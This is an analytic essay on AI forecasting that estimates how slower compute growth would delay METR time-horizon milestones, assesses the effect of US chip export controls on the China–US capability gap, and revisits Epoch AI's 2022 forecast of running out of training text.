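A forecaster who expects AI developers' computing power to grow more slowly can estimate the effect on capabilities without guessing from old embargoes. Compute is an input to capability, so the forecaster can predict compute growth first and then apply the pass-through to find the change in capability growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this for METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

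### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues begin with two equations. One gives the time horizon:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*Y* is the horizon, *C* is training compute, and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Training methods that are twice as efficient have the same effect as twice the compute. *F* can be any smooth function. The other equation describes how the methods improve:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

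*E* is experimental compute, which developers use to try out methods rather than to train the final model. A higher λ means experiments bring more progress, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster as methods get better. The constant *k* only sets the scale.

The result takes four steps.

1. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that efficiency grows at the rate *k* × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. If *E* grows steadily, the growth of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth of *E*. Were *A* to grow faster than that, the denominator would outgrow the numerator and slow it down.
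2. The first equation implies that the horizon's growth equals γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*), where γ is the percentage by which 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon.
3. If developers divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate, *g*. The horizon then grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*.
4. The horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth.

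These are growth rates of logarithms, so halving compute growth means slowing it from, say, fourfold to twofold a year. This doubles the horizon's doubling time. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the time *A* needs to settle at its new growth rate. They estimate that this takes only months while compute is growing so fast.

The causal claim comes from the equations, not from the two trends. Staff numbers also grew steadily in those years, and a straight line would fit them equally well.

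### The test on two model families

If γ is constant, models that share a training method but differ in compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

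Whitfill and colleagues fitted one common slope to 30 data points, allowing a different starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the largest ones short of data for their size. To correct for this, they replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training result, which raised R² to 0.949.

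The corrected slope gives γ = 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The fit holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only for two families, and some flattening remains. It also tests only the link between training compute and the horizon, not the equation for algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of the model's predicted effect.

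### Why later milestones slip more

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They projected it to 2030 using the company's spending plans, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterwards. They also assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. In this projection, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

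At 50% reliability, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than in the baseline forecast. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by only two years.

The delays differ because a slowdown costs time on every doubling that comes after it:

delay = *t* × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)

Here *t* is the time from the start of the slowdown to when the baseline would have reached the milestone. With a seven-month doubling time, the baseline goes from one week to one month in about 14 months, but the delay grows by two years. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon reaches any given length later, and more of its growth to that length happens at the slower rate.

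A conversion by hand needs only logarithms. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Suppose that at the start of 2028 this falls to 2.5-fold, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing. Then

log 2.5 ÷ log 4 = 0.66

The horizon grows at 66% of its earlier rate, so METR's doubling time lengthens from 131 days to 198. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes at the beginning of 2026.

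| 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Baseline | With slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 5.0 | October 2027 | October 2027 | None |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | January 2029 | August 2029 | 7 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 11.9 | April 2030 | June 2031 | 14 months |

On this faster trend, models reach a one-month horizon before the slowdown begins. The four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues project for this milestone therefore depends on their assumptions of a seven-month doubling time and a much sharper slowdown. Their method can still be used with newer numbers, and their web tool converts any compute path into a horizon path.

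### Adding researchers

The assumption that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress makes the arithmetic simple, but researchers presumably matter too. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour a weight of 0.67 in research and compute a weight of 0.33, and set λ/β to 0.95. The horizon's growth is then proportional to

*g*(compute) + 0.95 × [0.33 × *g*(compute) + 0.67 × *g*(staff)]

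They find that halving compute growth lowers the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. The difference is small because slower growth in training compute still has its full direct effect, and because staff grows much more slowly than compute. If a funding shortage also slowed hiring, the fall would be closer to 50%.

The staff figure may be too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that put staff growth at the leading laboratories at two- to threefold a year. The next table shows the effect of slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year, under several assumptions about algorithmic progress.

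| What drives algorithmic progress | Fall in the horizon's growth | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 50% | 100% |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 43% | 86% |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 2.5-fold a year | 38% | 76% |
| Neither: efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year regardless | 26% | 53% |
| Neither: efficiency grows 10-fold a year regardless | 19% | 38% |

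The assumptions matter even more if compute stops growing. The horizon eventually stops growing too if experimental compute is the only input, but it keeps growing at about a quarter of its earlier rate with staff growing 2.5-fold a year.

Nobody has settled how easily researchers can substitute for experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt by Whitfill and Wu to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, and suggest two other methods. Laboratories could give teams random amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

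### Progress through software alone

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck. This rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. They say their results hold only until such a singularity begins.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate even without additional compute or staff. Suppose that a one-point rise in the ECI makes AI research *x*% more productive, and that this eventually makes algorithms *x*% more efficient. On their figures, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI, so the original point leads to another 0.065*x* points. Progress would accelerate if this were more than one point, which requires *x* to be above about 15.

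Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate *x* at 9, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that value, each point brings about 0.6 of a further point, which brings another 0.35, and the additions keep shrinking toward zero. Slower growth in compute and staff then still slows capability growth in the same proportion in the long run, though capability takes longer to settle at its new rate. They are very unsure of these numbers. They think *x* has been rising and don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

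### Whether the relation stays constant

The relation between compute and horizon may already have changed. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the horizon both grew about 3.3-fold a year. If compute growth then rose to fourfold a year, a proportional model would shorten the horizon's doubling time from seven months to about six. METR's estimate for models released since 2023 is 4.3 months, or 5.4 months on its older set of tasks. Something other than the amount of compute probably sped up the trend, and training models to reason is an obvious candidate. The comparison is loose, though, because the fourfold figure includes compute that OpenAI uses to serve customers.

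The Llama and Qwen data suggest the opposite. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the fit improved slightly (R² rose from 0.949 to 0.972), and the projected delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Such a small gain in fit, from 30 data points that are not independent, is weak evidence for five extra years of delay. The change in delay does show how sensitive forecasts of distant milestones are to a curve that the data can hardly distinguish from a straight line.

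Developers could also shift compute from experiments to training runs. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Using all of it for final training runs would allow a tenfold increase in training compute, equal to about 17 months of growth at fivefold a year, but would leave none for experiments. A slowdown in total compute may therefore take a year or more to show up in training runs, and experiments would lose compute first.

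### How far algorithmic progress depends on compute

The last two rows of the pass-through table treat algorithmic progress as a function of time, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that much of it depends on compute. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models that it replaced after 2017, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

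Most other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as better optimisers, gave less than a twofold gain each, and they found no sign that these gains grew with scale. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they estimate that methods became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They attribute 88% of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. If this is right, limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. They would also make good methods harder to recognise, since a method whose advantage appears only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small experiment.

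The extrapolation is long, starting from models with at most 29 million parameters. The 88% is also less relevant to the METR trend than it appears. METR's series begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain any of the progress since then. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, so although it shows that the gain from a new method can depend on scale, it does not show that the gains of the past three years did.

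Ho and colleagues left the same question open. In their main estimate, a better method adds the same amount of ability at any level of compute. If better methods instead make ability rise faster with compute, developers with the most compute gain the most from them.

Even the speed of algorithmic progress is in dispute. For pretraining, Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of threefold a year and another of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. For the whole training process, they list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold. The 3.5-fold figure comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who inferred it from the horizon growth that compute didn't explain, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. These estimates are too uncertain to narrow the pass-through much. For a slowdown that lasts several years, a pass-through between one half and one seems defensible, with more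 weight on the upper part of that range.

### Lead times

Whitfill and colleagues based their projected slowdown on OpenAI's plans. In 2025, Epoch AI gave a general reason to expect one. It argued that investors won't fund a thousandfold expansion all at once because the returns are too uncertain. They fund a tenfold step and wait to see how much revenue the resulting models bring in before deciding on the next. Each step takes longer than the last because it requires larger construction projects.

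| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

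Epoch AI summarises these figures as one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with the longer lead times.

Most of that delay comes from letting the lead times accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year for each would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI lets the lead times accumulate because it assumes each stage has to finish before the next can start. A company that began a new data centre before the last one had paid off would lose much less time. Epoch AI itself mentions that developers can apply for permits before they have funding, that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and that lead times might grow by only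 four months per tenfold step.

The delayed path implies that the value of OpenAI's compute grows about 1.5-fold a year on average instead of 2.2-fold, which cuts its logarithmic growth roughly in half. Chips also get about 30% more cost-effective each year, so growth in computing power would slow less, from 2.9-fold to about twofold a year. If this slowdown passed through fully to the horizon, the horizon's logarithmic growth would fall by about a third.

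### Compute and spending by late 2026

So far, spending has grown faster than Epoch AI's starting trend. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. The record size of a single data centre, as tracked by Epoch AI, has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If lead times were already holding back the largest projects, this record should be growing more slowly. However, data centres that opened in 2026 were planned when budgets were much smaller, so the longest lead times in the table have yet to be tested.

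OpenAI's plans have also grown. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, describes a 25% increase in its projected spending to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports the higher figure from an investor presentation. These larger totals have a limited effect on a trend forecast. Raising every year's spending in proportion, from the $600 billion plan to the $856 billion one, would be a level shift of 43%, equal to about three months of growth at fourfold a year, and the later slowdown would remain.

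The yearly spending path is more informative. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the broker Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and arrived at $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. Growth from $50 billion in 2026 to $184 billion in 2031 is only 1.3-fold a year. With chips improving at their usual rate, computing power would grow 1.7-fold a year. If that slowdown passed through fully, METR's doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to almost a year. OpenAI will presumably sign more contracts before 2031, which would raise the spending path, while construction delays would lower it.

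### Chips, power and money

Chip production limits how long any company's compute can grow faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which left them room to outgrow the total. If they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the world's stock, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, fourfold annual growth would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a level that may already be $1 trillion in 2027.

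Epoch AI sees some evidence that the 2.5-fold yearly growth in newly sold computing power is slowing further, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips. Raw computing power may also understate growth in the useful supply, since the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while chip computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Chips can't start work until they have buildings and electricity. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts supply at about 70% of demand. They add that the chip designer Broadcom expects the timing of new capacity to depend on land, power and data-centre buildings. These shortages delay compute that customers have already agreed to buy, so they are more likely to cause a level shift than a lasting change of slope, unless they get worse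 each year.

Evidence conflicts on whether money will limit compute growth. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder, capital spending at five large technology companies has been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing 23%. If those trends continue, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck, with a gigawatt of capacity costing as much as $50 billion.

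Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before the company's revenue surged. But Broadcom or Google guaranteed part of the payments on most of that debt. Lenders who lacked Broadcom's guarantee and were also last in line for repayment asked for 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. The case shows that a laboratory can borrow tens of billions of dollars with a rich supplier's backing, but it is weaker evidence that one could borrow the trillions that a continued fourfold trend would soon require.

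Spending forecasts already include a sharp slowdown in growth. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the large cloud companies' investment rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying nearly flat until 2030. If spending is flat, the computing power added each year would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.3-fold a year.

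A compute forecast of this kind also depends on the capability forecast it is meant to correct. Better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more chips. According to Epoch AI's financing study, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Its compute spending rose too. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their fuller model, whereas Whitfill and colleagues take the compute path as given. If capability exceeds the forecast, developers will probably buy more compute than they planned, which makes the slowdown milder or later. If capability falls short, they will find it harder to raise money, and the slowdown will be deeper than their current plans imply.

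## Export controls: what happened to the trend

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted which AI chips companies can sell to China, while American developers can buy as many as they can afford. The controls are a natural experiment because they affect one group of developers but not the other, and researchers didn't arrange them. If capability follows compute as closely as Whitfill and colleagues assume, Chinese models should have kept falling further behind. On the broadest measures, they have stayed roughly four to eight months behind. The controls may still have had a large effect, because Chinese developers found partial substitutes for the missing chips and nobody knows how far they would have got without the controls.

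### The rules and their dates

The first rule, in October 2022, stopped sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia then sold a slower version, the H800, until a second rule blocked it in October 2023. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the next substitute, the H20, but relented three months later. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200.

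A broader plan, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, never took effect. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

The same November rule, in force since the 19th, targets chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for one data centre, or a group of linked ones, is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

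### What people predicted

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2024) judged that the controls had limited success and were counterproductive because they pushed China to develop its own industry. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim argued that the controls had substantially slowed China despite late enforcement. But he also expected Chinese models to match American benchmark results in 2025, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, while the US kept a larger lead in total compute. He reasoned that controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough for one large model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and serving users.

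Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) predicted that the gap would probably not narrow much over the next two to three years, and gave reasons why it might widen. Anthropic's *2028* describes two scenarios for that year and suggests that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both chip smuggling and the copying of American models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and favours stricter controls.

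### China's share of compute

Heim was right about compute. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the US has acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power but 18% of its AI chips, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Because the figures start in 2022, they don't show how much the controls reduced China's share. They also rely mainly on customs records, which don't reliably capture smuggled chips.

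A country with a small share of the world's AI computing capacity can still expand its own capacity quickly. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Capacity would have grown just as fast in a country that kept a constant share, and still 2.6-fold a year in one whose share halved over three years.

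China's share also looks larger on a broader measure, total computing capacity. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes the engineer Wu Hequan, who puts China at 21% and the US at 46%.

### Training compute of Chinese models

Several leading Chinese models of 2025 used surprisingly little training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, released in January, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, took 4.2 × 10²⁴. Both figures are about a fifth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145 on the ECI, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

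Between these two Chinese models, the score rose by about 6 points in under ten months, or 7 points a year, with almost no increase in training compute. That is half the rate at the frontier. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and scored almost the same as Kimi K2 Thinking, so Chinese developers sometimes had more compute than their best models needed.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically. It tentatively guesses that the gap in total compute, including experiments, has changed little, and that this is why the capability gap has been fairly steady.

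### The capability gap in months

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago American models were as capable as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI uses the ECI, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) applies a similar statistical method to its own benchmarks. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated the gap for Moonshot's new Kimi K3 with both the ECI and an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The estimate for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

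| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, 2023 to 2025 | ECI | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI benchmarks | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI benchmarks | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, nearest US models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, nearest US models | 1.2–1.6 |
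| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, fitted trend lines | 2.9 |

The measured lag behind American models depends more on the choice of tests than on the choice of model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, it looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which were chosen before CAISI saw any results and include some unpublished ones, it matched a model from eight months earlier. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability.

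Other results also vary by subject. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks, whereas CAISI put GLM-5.2 only four months behind in that field.

These differences explain how Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) could appear in the same month as estimates of a five-month gap. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found the gap "effectively closed" in March 2026, when the best American model led by 2.7%. Heim's prediction that China would catch up in 2025 was right on Stanford's measure, since DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model that February, but wrong on the ECI. In December 2025 the best American model scored 154 on the ECI and the best Chinese model 145, a gap of seven or eight months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points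 a year.

It is too early to say that the gap has narrowed from its earlier average of seven months. K3's preliminary ECI score has a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equal to almost four months of frontier progress. The estimates also predate GPT-6. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, in which a frontier laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of training and the others then learn to copy it. Most leading Chinese models are open, so a narrow gap may just mean that a cycle is near its end.

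A gap in months can also shrink while the gap in ability grows. Epoch AI found that open models released since January 2026 were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind closed ones. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, not four. One likely reason is that a big new release widens the gap in points immediately, while the gap in months grows only as time passes.

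### How Chinese developers got around the controls

DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800 chips. It released V3 in December 2024, more than a year after the US banned sales of the H800 to China. A developer that stockpiled chips before a rule takes effect can keep using them for years, so the rule limits growth in its compute rather than cutting what it already has.

Other chips arrived despite the rules. SemiAnalysis calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That is five times the maximum AI power capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre, described as one of China's largest in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). According to the Longterm Wiki, Huawei also used a front company to obtain about 3 million advanced chip dies from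 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, equal in computing power to about a million H100s.

Chinese-made chips replace only a small part of what the controls block. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The Horinger data centre has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

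Developers can also save compute by training on the outputs of a stronger model, which is often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks distillation could make training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times. The evidence is limited, and the gains vary widely between benchmarks. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 80%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%. Distillation also doesn't replace the large-scale reinforcement learning that reasoning models need.

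By a rough calculation, all these savings may have made Moonshot's methods about seven times as efficient as those behind GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 ECI points. On a speculative estimate, GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, so it should have scored 18 points higher, but it scored only 5 points higher. The 13-point difference corresponds to the sevenfold gain in efficiency. Some of that gain is ordinary progress, since Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5, and the rest could come from distillation, published research or Moonshot's own ideas.

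tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a part built from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the US through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They want to know how fast China could advance if American developers slowed down. A gap in months can't answer that, because the part that depends on American models would slow down too.

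### Comparing the two lines before and after

A standard way to analyse a natural experiment is to compare the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected one:

effect = (China after − China before) − (US after − US before)

With the quantities in logarithms, this gives the percentage by which the controls changed Chinese compute or capability. The ECI gap series starts in 2023, too late for the "before" terms. They can come from training compute instead, which can be estimated as roughly six times a model's parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, and GLM-130B, released that August by a group at Tsinghua University, provide a starting point.

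| | US model | Chinese model | US compute ÷ Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | GLM-130B, 3.1 × 10²³ | 8 |
| 2025, largest runs | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Qwen3-Max, 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 33 |
| 2025, OpenAI and Alibaba | GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Qwen3-Max, 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| 2025, OpenAI and Moonshot | GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Kimi K2 Thinking, 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 16 |

If we compare the largest runs, Chinese training compute fell to a quarter of what it would have been had it kept pace with the US. If we compare GPT-5 with Qwen3-Max, it rose to nearly double that level, and if we compare GPT-5 with Kimi K2 Thinking, it fell to half. We can't determine even the direction of the effect from so few models, some of which have speculative compute figures.

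Even with better data, the design would still assume that both lines would have moved in parallel without the controls. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule and set off an investment boom that was much larger in the US. Brookings cites both limited capital and the controls as reasons Chinese laboratories lack compute. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in a single year. A simple comparison would attribute the effects of this spending gap to the controls as well.

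The design also assumes that the controls didn't affect the American trend. Chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may go to American buyers instead, which would exaggerate the effect on relative compute. Distillation, by contrast, hides part of the effect on capability, because it raises the Chinese trend as the American one rises. The method also needs a clear starting date, but the US tightened, relaxed and replaced its rules several times in four years.

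A causal estimate is therefore more useful, even if it is rough. If the controls have left leading Chinese developers with half the compute they would otherwise have, the conversion above implies a loss of 4.5 ECI points, or about four months of frontier progress. If they have left these developers with a third, the loss is about six months. Both figures are probably too high, because a developer closer to the frontier gains less from copying it. If money limited these developers' compute more than the controls did, the effect could be close to zero.

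A forecast that extends the trend in Chinese models since 2023 already includes the effect of the controls, so subtracting these months would count that effect twice. The forecast needs adjusting only for changes in the controls, such as the new limit on rented chips.

### How long the effect takes

A ban on AI chips should start to affect new models after one to two years. Buyers need roughly 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips, and developers need another 6 to 18 months to produce a model with them. Services that run existing models are affected sooner. These figures are judgments about normal lead times, not measurements of past controls, and stockpiles can lengthen the delay, as DeepSeek's did.

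Controls on chip-making machines take much longer to have an effect. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has been unable to buy the most advanced lithography machines since 2019, and by about 2023 the lack of them was clearly limiting its chips. On that pattern, equipment controls introduced in 2025 would reduce Chinese chip production in the late 2020s and affect AI models from around 2030. Controls on memory chips and chip-design software probably fall in between. A forecast to 2028 could therefore leave out a new equipment control almost entirely but would have to include a new chip ban.

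The remote-access rule could act faster than either, because a developer that loses rented chips loses compute it was already using. AIAIAI.FYI reports that existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. If models take 6 to 18 months to develop, the first clearly affected releases would come between August 2027 and August 2028. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. It thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and use foreign data centres to run their models, which would reduce the effect.

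The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has a reason to stress the damage from export controls.

Even if the estimate is right, slower releases don't necessarily mean slower progress. Suppose Moonshot now releases a model every six months, and each is five months behind the frontier at release. Its best model is between 5 and 11 months behind, or 8 on average. If it releases every 12 months and each model is still five months behind at release, the range becomes 5 to 17 months and the average 11, but the slope stays the same. This is a level shift. If each release instead brings only as much improvement as before, there is a slope change: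 the slope halves, and Moonshot falls another six months behind every year. It would take at least two releases under the new rule to tell which has happened.

### When the break is in the release dates

A government can also change the visible trend without changing what developers can build. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

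The withdrawal shows up in only some trend lines. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, three days before the order, so a chart that dates each model by its first release shows nothing unusual. A chart of the best model available on each day shows a 19-day drop, which is a temporary pulse. If the department had acted a week earlier, before the release, the first chart would have shown a delay of about three weeks. That delay could easily be mistaken for slower progress, even though Anthropic's ability to build such models would have been the same.

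Choosing a date is difficult even without government orders. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got the nearly equal Fable 5 on 9 June. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027. That would be 12 months after Anthropic's staff had access, 11 after the partners did and 9 after the public got Fable 5. Forecasters who want to know what developers can build should use the earliest known date, though even that may be uncertain, since the February version may have differed from the April one.

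Release limits can also make the gap between the two countries look smaller at first. scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to catch up partly because American laboratories were holding back their best models while the legal situation was unclear. Later, the same limits could widen the gap, because Chinese developers would have fewer strong models to distil. According to Interconnected, many people confidently predicted this after the government's action against Mythos and Fable. If they are right, a forecaster who mistakes the apparent narrowing for real catch-up will raise the Chinese trend line shortly before it should come down.

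## Data exhaustion: a predicted break and its outcome

In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI predicted that developers would use up the best human-written text by about 2024. Developers have since trained models on several times as much text as the researchers thought was available, and their capabilities have kept improving. The forecast is a good test case because the researchers published their numbers, revised them two years later and explained the change.

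### The 2022 estimate

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the amount of text that developers train on with the amount that exists. The largest training set in October 2022 held about 2 trillion words, and training sets had been doubling in size every 16 months. The paper projected this growth both by extending the past trend and by using a forecast of training compute. Compute can be used this way because the optimal amount of training text for a model grows with the square root of compute.

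They estimated the total stock of text with five models. One multiplied the number of internet users by the number of words each person writes in a year. The combined estimate was 740 trillion words, with an interval whose upper end was a thousand times its lower end.

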